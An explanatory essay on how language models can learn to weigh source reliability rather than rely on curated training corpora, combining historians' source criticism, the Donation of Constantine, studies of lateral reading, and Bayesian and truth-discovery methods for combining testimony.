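# Teaching language models to weigh source reliability rather than trust curated corpora

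## What is the difference between trusting a corpus and weighing a source?

A language model is a computer program that continues text with the words its training makes likely to follow. Any fact it states in answer to a question comes either from the text its developers trained it on or from documents supplied with the question, and both contain mistakes. A developer who wants true answers has two broad strategies. One is to trust a corpus (a collection of text), which means that people decide beforehand which text is fit to learn from and keep the rest away from the model. The other is to weigh sources, which means that the model sees text of mixed quality and learns how much each source should count. Researchers often use a model's "beliefs" as shorthand for what it will state as true when asked.

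### How facts get into a model

Most of what a model can state comes from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text from a very large collection. The Allen Institute for AI publishes unusually complete records of this stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining collection of about 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which web pages supplied 76.1% and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supplied 0.04%. Commercial developers disclose less. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) describes the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 only in general terms (public internet text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models) and mentions deduplication and classification among the filtering methods.

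In training, the model predicts the next token, and the training program compares the prediction with the token that actually follows. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual token a little likelier next time. No step checks whether the passage is true. After enough passages that give 1066 for the Battle of Hastings, the model gives 1066 too, without being shown a document. What it can state from its weights alone is its parametric knowledge. *LMEnt* (2025), which tracked facts through pretraining, found that the model forgot some facts it had learned while still learning others as training went on.

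Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of examples, and developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that this set is often orders of magnitude smaller than the pretraining set. Fine-tuning seems a poor way to correct facts. *The Future of Facts* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which models learned new facts slowly during fine-tuning and sometimes began to make up more. Fine-tuning may mainly teach a model to use what it already learned in pretraining.

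In retrieval, a search program fetches documents while the model is answering and adds them to the text the model reads, without changing the model's weights. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) gives some of the reasons developers turned to retrieval: facts in the weights go stale and are hard to trace to a source. A retrieved document usually comes with some provenance, or information about where it came from and who made it. It can also contradict another document or the model's parametric knowledge, which researchers call a knowledge conflict.

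### One bridge, two dates

In an invented example, the town of Harnley opened a footbridge in 1931. The council's register, kept by the town clerk, gives the opening date as 2 May. Three web pages give 16 May: a travel blog, a quiz site and a page on local history. Someone asks a model when the bridge opened.

A developer who trusts a corpus settles the bridge's date before anyone asks about it. The people building the collection admit council records and leave out blogs, quizzes and amateur history, so the model is exposed to 2 May but never to 16 May. They choose sources by type, without checking the date itself.

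Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model pretrained on error-free text would still generate falsehoods. They compare writing with the yes-or-no task of telling valid statements from invalid ones. A model's error rate when it writes is roughly at least twice its error rate on that task, and arbitrary facts such as dates follow no pattern that would help with the task. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The date in the register is also an arbitrary fact that appears only once. Removing the three web pages would keep the model from learning the wrong date, but it may not learn the right one either.

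A well-written local-history page may also pass the quality filter (a rule or classifier that keeps or discards documents), and then the collection holds both dates with nothing to mark the difference. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiments put 59.0% of its probability on the correct solution. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the figure was between 43.5% and 48.8% across model sizes. This amounts to no preference for the correct answer, because the shortfall below half came from the lengths of the solutions. The models did favor the correct solution over one other false rule, for reasons Krestnikov could not determine.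 Three pages that repeat one wrong date resemble the consistent errors more than the random ones, though results from mathematics may not carry over to local history. The three pages also outnumber the register, so a model that merely reproduced the frequencies in all four documents would give 2 May one chance in four.

To weigh sources, a model must use what it can learn about each document's origin, so giving it mixed text is not enough. The clerk recorded the date at the time, as part of the job, while the web pages were written some eighty years later. If the quiz site and the local-history page both took their date from the blog, the three pages count as one source because they are not independent. Sources are independent when they did not copy each other or draw on the same earlier source. Historians' routine for such questions consists of external criticism (is the document genuine?)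 and internal criticism (what does it mean, and could its author know the truth and wish to tell it?). A model that followed this routine would answer 2 May, cite the register, and mention that several websites give 16 May, probably all from one blog.

When curators choose a corpus badly, readers of the model's answers have no sign of it, because the curators removed the conflicting sources before training. Readers can still find the disagreement between sources when a model weighs them badly, but anyone who can imitate a trustworthy source can sway the model's answers.

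### Where reliability can enter

Developers can address source reliability when they choose the training text, when they label it, when they reward the model's behaviour in later training, and when the model reads documents to answer a question.

Choosing a corpus can involve more than keeping or dropping pages. Ettinger and colleagues sorted web pages by a quality score and varied how often each page appeared. In one example of their method, they drop the bottom 40% of the text and include the top 5% seven times. This is a kind of weighting, but the developers fix it in advance and apply it to whole pages, whether or not a given sentence on them is true. They also removed near-identical documents, which would catch Harnley's three web pages if they were straight copies, but not if each writer had rephrased the sentence.

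The same choice comes up at retrieval. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) contrasts older retrieval systems, which typically drew on small vetted databases, with assistants that must sort through arbitrary pages from the open web. A developer who let the model search only the county archive would be trusting a corpus when the model answers.

Labelling means attaching a source, such as a web address, to each training document. Without labels, "the bridge opened on 16 May" is identical text whether a council clerk or a quiz writer typed it. Labels let the model connect statements from the same source across documents, and those under the council's address may agree with the rest of the collection more often than those under the quiz site's. The labels don't include reliability ratings, so the model has to learn any judgement about a source through training.

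Rewards are used in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a program scores the model's answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward depends only on getting the right date, an answer from the register scores the same as a lucky guess. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. All 256 had passed a check on the final answer, yet 33.2% cited several pages that traced back to one origin.

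Their remedy is a reward that grades the evidence. A judging model works through up to six checks in order and stops at the first failure:

1. The main claim cites a relevant document.
2. At least two cited sources support the claim.
3. Those sources have independent origins.
4. The answer notices any conflict among the documents.
5. The answer attributes the conflict to particular sources or, where there is none, claims no more and no less than the sources support.
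6. Where there is a conflict, the answer weighs authority, recency and internal consistency in resolving it.

The number of the failed check becomes a label *y*, a clean pass counts as 7, and the reward is (*y* − 1)/6.

Harnley is an awkward case for this scheme. An answer of 16 May that cites the three copied pages passes two checks, fails on independence, and scores 2/6. An answer of 2 May that cites only the register fails one check earlier, because it has no second source, and scores 1/6. Zhao and colleagues intend the reward to complement a check on correctness, so the case hardly refutes them. But it suggests that good judgement is hard to write down as a rule, because a historian would often prefer one good record to any number of copies.

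The last stage is answering, when the model has to decide between the documents it has been given. Schlichtkrull (2024), in *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, observes that researchers do not typically expect retrieval systems to distrust what they retrieve, and that users with no other information often treat search rank as a sign of trustworthiness. Schlichtkrull proposes supplying a short background check on each outlet, with details such as its ownership, funding and record with fact-checkers.

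Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested a situation similar to the Harnley case. They gave 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organisations. The models favoured a government source over a social media account, but showing the account's version twice reversed the preference, even though no second source had been added. This suggests that the register could lose to three web pages, though the models tested are much older than today's best. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites a similar result from a test called GroupQA, in which several paraphrases of one argument could outweigh distinct support.

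A developer doesn't have to pick a single point. A sensible system might drop spam before pretraining, label what remains, reward answers that trace copies to their origin, and fetch the register when someone asks about the bridge. Weighing sources probably requires some prior trust anyway, because somebody must decide which sources or answers are good before good judgement can be rewarded, and that decision is itself a little curation.

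### Reliable, true, popular, official

A source's reliability is how often its claims turn out to be right, so a reliable source can still be wrong about a particular claim. Suppose the Harnley clerk copied the date from the printed programme, and rain then delayed the ceremony by two weeks. The blog would be right about the bridge, but the register would still be the more reliable source because nearly everything in it is right.

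In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) test separately how models respond to a source's reliability and to a claim's truth. They take a question with a numerical answer, multiply the true answer by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3, and attribute the result to one of 132 news outlets with existing reliability ratings, so a reliable outlet can be given a false number and an unreliable one the true number. They then measure how far the model moves from its first answer. Source discernment means moving further for a more reliable outlet. Truth discernment means moving further when the claim would bring the model closer to the truth, and a model could have one kind of discernment without the other.

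Training data that don't separate trusting a corpus from weighing a source can teach a model to ignore evidence. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) describes fact-checking data in which every claim with a low-trust source had the label "refutes", and every supported claim had only high-trust sources. A model could do well on such data by reading only the trust rating. It would then reject the blog's date for the rained-off ceremony without examining it.

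A source's popularity is how many people read, follow or copy it. The blog may have a hundred thousand readers and the register two a year. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that, across 13 models, the size of a model's shift had a correlation of 0.07 with the outlet's popularity and 0.03 with its reliability. Both correlations are close to zero, though the one with popularity is slightly larger. How much a source publishes can also be confused with its credibility. *The Synthetic Web* (2026), a test built on artificial websites, sets the two independently, so a model gains nothing by trusting whichever site has the most articles.

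Authority comes from office or recognised standing. Harnley's council has the job of keeping the register, which gives readers more reason to trust the register's dates for council business than its account of how large the crowd was. Ashkinaze and colleagues make the same point with Drugs.com, which is more credible on drugs than on films. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a core limitation of giving each source one overall rating, which is that a source's credibility depends on the claim. Officials also have interests. Schuster and colleagues, who think trust in institutions is generally good, point out that lobbyists can capture institutions, and hold that no ranking of sources is perfect in every context. Ahdritz and Kleiman note that even an outlet whose stated facts are consistently accurate may be slanted or selective in what it covers.

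A lively blog post may read better than a clerk's one-line entry. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) treats choosing which source to trust when sources conflict as an unsolved problem, and proposes tests that separate a source's authority from the persuasiveness of its writing. Such a test would change a document's date or provenance while keeping the candidate answers fixed, then count how often the model switches its answer when it should and when it shouldn't.

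## How do historians decide how far to trust a source?

Historians cannot observe the past, so they work from the traces it left, most of them written by people who may have been mistaken or lying. In *Introduction to the Study of History*, Langlois and Seignobos (1898) compare the historian to a chemist who knows a series of experiments only from his laboratory boy's report. To work out what happened, the historian has to trace the steps between the event and the surviving document. Somebody saw the event or heard about it, interpreted it, and wrote it down for some purpose, and then other people made copies. Errors or lies can enter at any of these steps, and the historian's method is mostly a list of places to look for them.

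A language model that sees only a document's words, without its address, date or layout, has less to go on than the chemist, who at least knows which boy wrote the report.

Langlois and Seignobos put external criticism first, then internal criticism, then the comparison of one document with another. *From Reliable Sources* (Howell and Prevenier, 2001) keeps this order, describing how historians choose, authenticate, decode, compare and finally interpret their sources.

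### Copies, authors and forgers

External criticism starts with the wording. Most ancient texts survive only as copies of copies, and scribes made mistakes. Suppose twenty manuscripts survive, eighteen with one reading and two with another. If scribes copied seventeen of the eighteen from the remaining one, all eighteen count as a single witness, and historians have to choose between the readings on their merits rather than by counting manuscripts.

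Editors work out which manuscripts were copied from which by comparing their errors. Scribes working separately from a clean original will not all make the same mistakes in the same places, so shared mistakes point to a shared ancestor. The editor groups the manuscripts by their errors, draws a family tree (a stemma), sets aside every copy whose parent survives, and compares what remains. Age is a poor guide to a manuscript's reliability, because a sixteenth-century copy of a good eleventh-century manuscript can be better than a careless copy from the twelfth.

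To work out which copy of a text the others came from, a reader needs to see the copies side by side, mistakes included. A model shown one passage has nothing to compare it with. Its pretraining data may contain many copies, but they are scattered through the collection. Deduplication does only part of an editor's work, because it removes extra copies without establishing which one the others came from.

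Historians next ask who wrote the document, where and when. Langlois and Seignobos hold that a document is "good for nothing" if all three are unknown. A good deal of the web would fail that standard. A name on the document is not enough to establish its author, since it may be forged. The forger Vrain-Lucas offered signed autographs of Cleopatra, Vercingetorix and Mary Magdalene to a collector called Chasles, who believed they were genuine.

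To check a claimed author, historians look at several things:

- **Handwriting.** Saint Bonaventure was born in 1221, so a poem that survives in eleventh-century handwriting cannot be his.
- **Language.** Forgers let slip words that nobody used at the supposed date.
- **Formulae.** Royal offices used set phrases, and a charter without them is spurious.
- **Events.** The author must have written after the latest event that the document mentions.
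- **Outside mentions.** If nobody quoted a charter before the seventeenth century, and the only scholar who saw it had a conviction for fraud, it is probably modern.

A model that sees only a document's text can check its language, its formulae and the events it describes, but not its handwriting. It also can't check whether other sources mention the document, unless it learned of those mentions in training. A model trained on trillions of tokens may know a period's vocabulary better than most people who would ask it, so it should be able to spot an old forgery by its language. A fake press release from last week is harder to spot because the forger and the real press office write the same English.

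The last external question is where the author got the information. Einhard, a ninth-century chronicler, took some passages from the Roman biographer Suetonius, and those passages are not evidence about the ninth century. Three chroniclers who agree about an event count as one source if two of them copied the third. Here too, historians can detect the copying from shared errors.

Suspicion can go too far. Langlois and Seignobos consider Père Hardouin, who attributed the works of Virgil and Horace to medieval monks, as ridiculous as Chasles.

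### What the author meant, knew and wanted

A genuine document can still be wrong, so historians also examine its content, a step called internal criticism. They start by working out what the words mean. The Latin word *vel* means "or" in classical writers but "and" in some medieval ones, and *suffragium* shifted from "vote" to "help", so a reader has to know when and where the author wrote. A model has probably seen both uses of *vel* many times, but without a date it has to guess from the context which one applies.

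Then the historian asks whether the author believed the statement and had grounds to. Langlois and Seignobos insist on asking this about each statement separately. A record of a sale contains a date, a place, a seller, a buyer, an object and a price, any of which could be wrong while the rest are right. Langlois and Seignobos scorn the usual shortcut of sorting authors into reliable and unreliable, then repeating whatever the reliable ones wrote. A quality filter that admits or rejects whole pages takes much the same shortcut.

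People misreport for gain, out of loyalty or vanity, to please their public, or to make a better story. Their motives may differ from ours, so a confession that looks damaging to us may have been a boast. Charles IX of France, for example, falsely boasted of having organised the Massacre of St Bartholomew.

Official records are less reliable than one might expect. Officials have to report that everything followed the rules, and they adjust the details when it didn't. Langlois and Seignobos think that nearly every report of proceedings contains some small untruth about the date, time, place or attendance. They also warn that people who must describe a ceremony are tempted to write it up from the programme, as the Harnley clerk may have done. The council's register is good evidence that the bridge opened, but somewhat weaker evidence for the date of 2 May.

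An honest author can also be mistaken, so historians ask whether the author was close enough to see what happened, whether anything distracted them, and how long they waited before writing it down. The manual treats memoirs written years later almost as second-hand documents. Most statements in most documents are second-hand. Even a general describing his own battle relies largely on what his officers told him, so the historian has to ask the same questions about the officers.

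Some statements deserve more trust than their authors do. A statement is more credible if it damages the case the author was making, or if readers at the time could easily have caught a lie. Details that the author mentions in passing and has no stake in are often accurate. So are large facts that change slowly, such as the existence of a city, because they are hard to get wrong.

Langlois and Seignobos do not treat style as evidence that a source is reliable. An orator or a practised liar can sound more convinced than an honest person who is unsure, and precise detail shows only that the author had imagination or nerve. They even make it a rule that the more artistically interesting a statement is, the more a historian should suspect it.

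All of this requires knowing who the author was, what they wanted, whom they were writing for, and how soon after the event they wrote. Sometimes the text includes these details in passing ("I stood on the bridge that morning"), but a dishonest author can invent them. A model given only the text often has little to go on besides content and style, and Langlois and Seignobos trust style less than any other evidence.

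### When witnesses agree

Criticism of a single document can establish only a probability. When only one document reports something, the manual allows historians to write only "Thucydides states that…", though it admits they seldom follow this rule. As a result, little-known periods with a single chronicler seem more settled than the French Revolution, which hundreds of people described and disagreed about.

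When two documents conflict, the historian rejects the suspect statement if the other is very probably true, and otherwise leaves the question open. The historian should not compromise between the two statements, just as nobody should conclude that two and two make four and a half because one person says four and another says five. Langlois and Seignobos also leave the question open when several suspect statements agree against a single unsuspected one.

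A strict historian who counted Harnley's three web pages as three witnesses would therefore not give any date. If all three pages trace back to the blog, only one suspect witness contradicts the register, and 2 May becomes the better answer.

Agreement between sources counts only if the observers were independent, and historians should not assume independence without evidence. Two people who watched the same event will notice different things and describe them in a different order. If their accounts match in every detail, they probably share an origin. Agreement is most convincing when accounts match on a few points but otherwise differ. Even writers who never copied each other may share a prejudice or an interest, so the manual recommends witnesses from different groups who worked under different conditions.

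Historians can't rely on the number of witnesses alone, either. Thousands of people testified that they had seen the devil, while no surviving account by a contemporary mentions seeing Pisistratus, the tyrant of ancient Athens. Historians still believe that Pisistratus existed and the devil didn't, because they also weigh testimony against what the sciences have established.

Probability theory provides a way to calculate the combined weight of testimony from independent witnesses, but not every practitioner wants to use numbers. *Evidence Explained*, a guide to citing historical sources, rejects labeling any document as generally "reliable", and it also rejects assigning numerical values to pieces of information and adding them up. It agrees with Langlois and Seignobos that repeating a dubious claim does not make it more credible.

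A model given several documents can do part of this step by comparing their wording and looking for shared errors. Without dates, it can't easily tell which document came first. If all of them drew on a press release that the model doesn't have, it may have no way to find that out.

### The Donation of Constantine

The Donation of Constantine is a document in the name of the Roman emperor Constantine, who ruled in the early fourth century. In it he gives Pope Sylvester, who has baptised him and cured his leprosy, permanent power over Rome, Italy and the western provinces. At least ten popes cited it, and from the ninth century to the fifteenth almost everyone thought it genuine. In 1440 the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla wrote an attack on it, which Christopher Coleman translated as *The Treatise of Lorenzo Valla on the Donation of Constantine* (1922).

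Several of Valla's arguments concern where the document came from. He read the Donation in Gratian's *Decretum*, a medieval collection of church law, and reported that the oldest copies of the *Decretum* did not contain it. Somebody had added it later, at a point where it interrupts the text. The added chapter names a life of Sylvester as its source, but Valla had seen many copies of that life and none contained the grant.

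Other arguments concern the wording. Roman decrees came from the Senate, or from the Senate and the Roman people. In the Donation, Constantine acts with his "satraps", a title that Valla had never seen given to a Roman official. Constantine also hands over a diadem of gold and gems, but in his time a diadem was a band of cloth.

The best argument that the Donation is a forgery is that it mentions Constantinople too early. It gives the pope supremacy over four other great seats of the Church, including Constantinople, but later has Constantine announce that he is going to build a city in his own name at Byzantium, which is Constantinople. Valla quotes a proverb about liars needing good memories in response to this contradiction.

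Langlois and Seignobos would class all of these as external arguments, because they bear on who wrote the document and when. Coleman calls Valla's study of words "internal criticism", presumably because the evidence lies inside the text. The terms "internal" and "external" easily cause this confusion, but the distinction depends on the question being asked, which here is whether the document is genuine.

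Valla's other arguments would have force even if the parchment were real. He thinks Constantine would not have made the donation, because rulers fight to enlarge their empires, Constantine had sons to provide for, and the Senate would have rebelled. He invents long speeches in which the sons, a senator and Sylvester himself all protest. This is internal criticism, since Valla is asking whether the supposed author could have meant what he wrote, but it is the weakest part of the treatise. People do surprising things, and Langlois and Seignobos warn against judging an author's interests by what we would want in his place.

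Valla's argument is stronger when he asks whether power ever changed hands. Nobody recorded which governors Sylvester appointed, or who later drove the popes out. The historian Eutropius, who lived under Constantine's sons, wrote that when the emperor Jovian gave up territory in a peace treaty, Rome had never done such a thing before. Eutropius could hardly have written that if Constantine had given away half the empire a generation earlier. Valla also owned many gold coins of Constantine and later emperors, but neither he nor anyone he knew of had seen a coin that a pope had issued as ruler of Rome in those years. In these arguments, Valla looks for corroboration from independent witnesses and finds none.

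Valla was right about the forgery, but he made mistakes. He mocks the forger for having Constantine choose Saint Peter "or" the popes as his patron, as if one excluded the other. But the Latin word is *vel*, and Coleman lists this passage among those where the forger used it to mean "and".

He was also secretary to King Alfonso of Aragon, who was in dispute with the pope over Italian territory, so a careful reader in 1440 had good reason to suspect his motives. But readers didn't have to take his word for much of his argument. Anyone with an old *Decretum* could look for the missing chapter, and any reader could notice the problem with Constantinople. When readers can check an argument, they need to rely much less on the character of the person making it.

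A model given only the text of the Donation could find the contradiction about Constantinople, and could use what it learned about Rome in training to question the mention of satraps. It couldn't learn from the text that the oldest copies of the *Decretum* lack the passage. But models are trained on text about Valla, so asking one whether the Donation is genuine mostly tests its memory.

### What a forgery is good for

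Historians distinguish relics from narratives. A relic is something left over from the past, such as a coin or a ruined wall, while a narrative is somebody's account of what happened. Ernst Bernheim, who wrote an influential German manual, called them *Überreste* (remains) and *Tradition*. The French historian Marc Bloch particularly valued evidence that people left without meaning to inform posterity, and called them witnesses in spite of themselves.

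The same document can be a narrative or a relic, depending on the question. The Donation is worthless as a narrative about the fourth century but excellent as a relic of the eighth. Coleman reports that its language points to the papal chancery, the office that wrote the popes' letters, and most probably to the time of Pope Paul I (757–767). The papacy was then breaking away from the emperor at Constantinople, and somebody seems to have wanted a legal basis for powers it had already taken over. The words that helped scholars date the forgery include "satraps" and a word for banners that Valla couldn't make out.

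How far to trust a biased document also depends on the question. Langlois and Seignobos point out that any idea in a document must have been in somebody's mind, so even a legend is good evidence of what people believed. Harnley's quiz site may be useless for finding out when the bridge opened but still be good evidence of what visitors now hear about it.

To use a document as a relic, a reader must know roughly when and where it was made and whether it is a forgery. The text alone seldom includes this information. Curators who removed the Donation from a training corpus would protect the model from a false claim about Constantine but lose some evidence about the eighth-century papacy. Leaving it in without a note would preserve that evidence but expose the model to the false claim. Including it with Valla's treatise seems better than either, if the model connects the two.

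### Historians, students and fact-checkers

Manuals describe how historians ought to read, but the psychologist Samuel Wineburg studied how they actually do. In *On the Reading of Historical Texts* (1991), he asked eight historians and eight high-school students to think aloud as they read eight documents about the Battle of Lexington, where the American Revolutionary War began. The high-school students' test scores were well above the average for those heading to college.

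The historians checked where a document came from before reading it 98% of the time, while the students did so 31% of the time. The historians ranked a passage from a school textbook as the least trustworthy document, below an extract from a novel. In the passage, the American militia "stood their ground", which contradicts eyewitness accounts from both sides. One of the best students ranked the same passage as the most trustworthy because it was "just reporting the facts".

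Wineburg attributes the difference between how the historians and the students read to their beliefs about what a text is. The students read to collect information, while the historians read each document as something a person had written to have an effect on somebody. Knowledge of the period doesn't explain the difference. Only half of the historians specialized in American history. One, a medievalist, could answer just a third of the questions on a short factual quiz about the Revolution but read the documents much as the specialists did. Two of the students knew more of the answers than one of the historians.

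A student began the extract from the novel by remarking that its details were bound to be inaccurate. By the last document, some of those details had become part of his picture of the battle because he had forgotten where they came from. A historian, reading a claim that the colonists had drawn up in "regular order", remembered that an earlier document had described their formation. He leafed back, found that it was the novel, laughed, and rejected the description. A language model that learns from documents without source labels can't trace a claim back to its source as the historian did.

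Historians can misjudge a source. Two of them (one from a pilot study) concluded that Ezra Stiles, the president of Yale, was a snob because he used the word "peasants" in his diary. Wineburg checked a historical dictionary and found that in 1775 the word could be an insult or simply mean people who worked the land. The percentages are rough because each group had eight readers and the documents covered one battle, but the gap between 98 and 31 percent is too wide to be explained by a few unusual readers.

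Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Reading Less and Learning More*, watched 10 historians with doctorates, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge live websites and search for information on social and political questions. Stanford News (2017) reported that the fact-checkers were the fastest and most accurate, and that unreliable sites easily deceived both the historians and the students.

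One task involved the American College of Pediatricians, which split from the main professional body for American pediatricians over adoption by same-sex couples. According to MiddleWeb's *Teach Students to Read Like Fact Checkers Do*, many of the historians judged the websites by features such as fonts and footnotes, and several of them decided that the breakaway group was more reputable.

The fact-checkers used lateral reading. They left an unfamiliar page almost at once and opened other pages to see what people said about the organisation behind it before deciding whether to come back. They also looked through the search results before choosing one, which Wineburg and McGrew call click restraint. Digital Promise, an education organisation, describes the fact-checkers as slower to reach their conclusions, which contradicts Stanford News. Perhaps they spent longer on the search results and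 saved more time afterwards. Stanford News is closer to the study, since Wineburg founded the Stanford group that ran it.

Wineburg's explanation for why the historians did so badly, as MiddleWeb reports it, is that they are used to relying on the overlapping safeguards that keep citations honest in scholarly publishing, whereas anyone can put footnotes on a website. Historians probably rely on archivists in a similar way. An archivist has usually established where a box of letters came from before a historian opens it, so much of the external criticism is already done and the historian can concentrate on close reading.

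The method itself may have the same tendency. Langlois and Seignobos call analysis of the document itself the chief instrument for establishing authorship, and use outside evidence to supplement and verify the result. That order suits a medieval charter, whose forger didn't know what later scholars would look for, but it doesn't suit a website, because the owner chooses everything on the page and knows what visitors find reassuring. Comparing the historians with the fact-checkers is a little unfair, since judging unfamiliar websites is a fact-checker's ordinary work, but the fact-checkers' habit is easy to describe and copy.

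To read laterally, a reader needs the name or address of the source and a way to look elsewhere. A model given bare text can't be misled by a logo or a font, but it can still be misled by footnotes and a scholarly tone. If the text names its publisher, the model can use what it learned about that publisher in training, though this may be out of date, and the model may have learned nothing about an obscure site. Schlichtkrull's background checks on media outlets would give the model the results of someone else's lateral reading. A model with a search tool could do its own, if it routinely checked other sources.

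## How can trust in a source be calculated?

Langlois and Seignobos held that criticism of a single document can only make its statements more or less probable. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the size of the change. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Even odds (1 to 1) mean 50%, and odds of 4 to 1 mean 80%. When a source asserts the claim,

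new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the source would assert the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that it would assert it if it were false. Suppose a source asserts a claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. The ratio is 4, so one report raises even odds that the claim is true to 4 to 1. Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, not the size of either one. A gossip site that reports every rumoured engagement reports all the real ones, but it also reports all the false ones, so its ratio is 1 and its reports don't change the odds that a rumour is true.

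If three independent sources each multiply the odds by 4, together they turn even odds into 64 to 1, or about 98.5%. If two of the sources only copied the first, they would have repeated its claim whether it was true or false, so each copy multiplies the odds by 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1. Sources are independent if, once you know whether the claim is true, one source's report gives no further clue to what another will report. Good sources can be independent and still agree often.

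Usually nobody knows for certain who copied whom. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) handles this by counting a possible copier as a fraction of a vote. In one example, three sources agree, each pair has a 40% chance of being linked by copying, and a copier copies 80% of what it publishes. The first source counts as one vote, the second as 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68, and the third as 0.68², or 0.46, for a total of 2.14 votes. With a likelihood ratio of 4 per full vote, even odds would become about 19 to 1, compared with 64 to 1 for three full votes and 4 to 1 for one.

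### When the source's reliability is unknown

The 80% and 20% have to come from somewhere, and a reader who meets an unfamiliar source doesn't have them. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, work out what to do with a measuring instrument that may or may not be working, and the same calculation fits a witness. With probability *r* the source is reliable and reports the truth. Otherwise it asserts the claim with probability *a*, whether or not the claim is true. The likelihood ratio is then

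(*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*) / ((1 − *r*)*a*)

When *r* and *a* are both 0.5, the ratio is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A claim with a prior probability of 0.1 has odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 3 to 9, or a probability of 0.25.

A report can make a claim more believable while lowering trust in its source. For example, someone who hears a stranger say that a zebra is loose in the high street may become slightly more inclined to believe it and much less inclined to trust the stranger. To see why, suppose 200 such claims, 20 of them true, are put to sources of this kind. Reliable sources get 100 of the claims and assert the 10 true ones. Unreliable sources get the other 100 and assert half of them, 5 true and 45 false. Of the 60 claims asserted, 15 are true (a quarter) and 10 came from a reliable source (a sixth). One report therefore raises belief in the claim from 0.1 to 0.25 and lowers trust in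 the source from 0.5 to about 0.17.

In this model, trust in the source falls when the claim's prior probability is below *a* and rises when it is above *a*. In one of Bovens and Hartmann's cases, trust drops from 0.26 to about 0.07 while belief in the hypothesis rises from 0.1 to about 0.16.

Corroboration can restore the trust a source loses by making an unlikely claim. If a second independent source of the same kind makes the same claim, belief in the claim rises to 0.5 and trust in each source recovers to 0.33. A third raises belief to 0.75 and returns trust to its starting value of 0.5.

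In their chapter *Testimony* (2003), Bovens and Hartmann observe that an odd claim can end up more credible than an ordinary one when several independent witnesses report it. Suppose witnesses name a culprit, and the unreliable ones pick a suspect at random. With two suspects, one witness makes the accusation 75% probable, and three who agree make it 96%. With ten suspects, one witness makes it only 55% probable, but three who agree make it 99%, because three people guessing at random would seldom all pick the same suspect out of ten.

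Bovens and Hartmann show that a second positive reading from the same instrument can occasionally support a hypothesis more than one from a new instrument. In one comparison, two positive readings from a single instrument raise the hypothesis's probability from 0.5 to 0.80, while one from each of two instruments raises it to 0.77. A broken instrument in that example seldom gives a positive reading, so two in a row suggest that the instrument works. But this assumes that a broken instrument produces each reading independently. A web page shown twice is only one reading, so the second showing has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the probability. The models that Schuster and colleagues tested still shifted towards the repeated claim.

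The model is a deliberate simplification. Real sources are seldom either perfect or useless, and the model can't represent a habitual liar, whose assertions should lower belief in a claim.

### Estimating sources and claims together

A reader comparing many sources could calculate each one's accuracy by counting its correct claims, but would need to know which claims are correct. Truth-discovery algorithms start with a guess about either the sources' accuracy or the correct claims, use it to calculate the other, and repeat. Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, summarise the principle that sources get more weight if they give true information more often, and information counts as true if it comes from heavily weighted sources. Their example is a search for the height of Mount Everest, where the most common answer among the top results was 29,035 feet but Wikipedia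 had the correct 29,029.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava use an example in which five sources list where five computer scientists work. Only Source 1 is right throughout.

| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
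| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

The first three sources alone give three different answers for Carey, so a vote among them produces a tie. To break it, the algorithm needs a weight for each source. If a source has accuracy *A* and there are *n* possible wrong answers, it gives the right answer with probability *A* and any particular wrong one with probability (1 − *A*)/*n*. The weight is the ratio of these probabilities, *nA*/(1 − *A*). At an accuracy of 0.8, one possible wrong answer gives the earlier ratio of 4. Five give a ratio of 20, because the same chance of error is spread over more answers.

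In round 1, every source starts with an accuracy of 0.8 and a weight of 20. The algorithm scores each answer by multiplying the weights of the sources that give it, scores unsupported answers 1, and divides each score by the total to get a probability. For Stonebraker, MIT scores 20 × 20 = 400, Berkeley scores 20 and the four other possible employers score 1 each, so MIT's probability is 400/424, or 0.94. Microsoft Research for Dewitt and Google for Halevy also get 0.94, Bernstein's undisputed employer gets nearly 1, and Carey's three employers get 0.32 each. A source's new accuracy is the average probability of its answers, which is 0.83 for Source 1, 0.65 for Source 2 and 0.47 for Source 3.

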